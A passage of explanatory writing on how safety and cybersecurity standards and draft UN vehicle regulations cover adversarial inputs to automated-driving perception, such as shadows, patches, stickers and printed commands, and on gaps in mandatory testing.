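A shadow that hides the edge of a road falls under ISO 21448 if a tree casts it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker does, but the model's error may be identical. Wang and colleagues found that their mapping model made the same kinds of error in their own unaltered road footage, including scenes with strong natural shadows, as it did under MIRAGE. Testing for natural failures could therefore uncover many of the weaknesses an attacker would look for. It is less likely to uncover weaknesses to patterns that almost never occur by chance, such as an optimised patch.

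UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need a certified system for managing cyber risks and have to test whether their protections work. Most of the threats they must consider, listed in an annex, concern software, communications and data, but the list also includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by placing a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Shining a lamp or infrared source on what a camera records would fit that description fairly well, while a sticker or printed command fits less clearly because the sensor records it accurately.

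The newest UN rules, a regulation on automated driving systems drafted for a vote in June 2026, take a broader approach. Manufacturers must present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe, and must keep monitoring their vehicles in use. Authorities can check the argument through audits and through tests on tracks and public roads. The draft compares the system with a competent and careful human driver, who would not stop for a sign in an advertisement or treat a dirty patch as a bend. Preventing these errors is therefore within the draft's general aim.

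These rules still leave the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and the approval authority. None of them requires a test with stickers, phantoms or written commands, or sets a maximum success rate for such attacks. A manufacturer can include harmless-looking inputs in its safety and security analysis, and an authority can ask why they are missing, but a car could meet the formal requirements without being tested against an adversarial patch.
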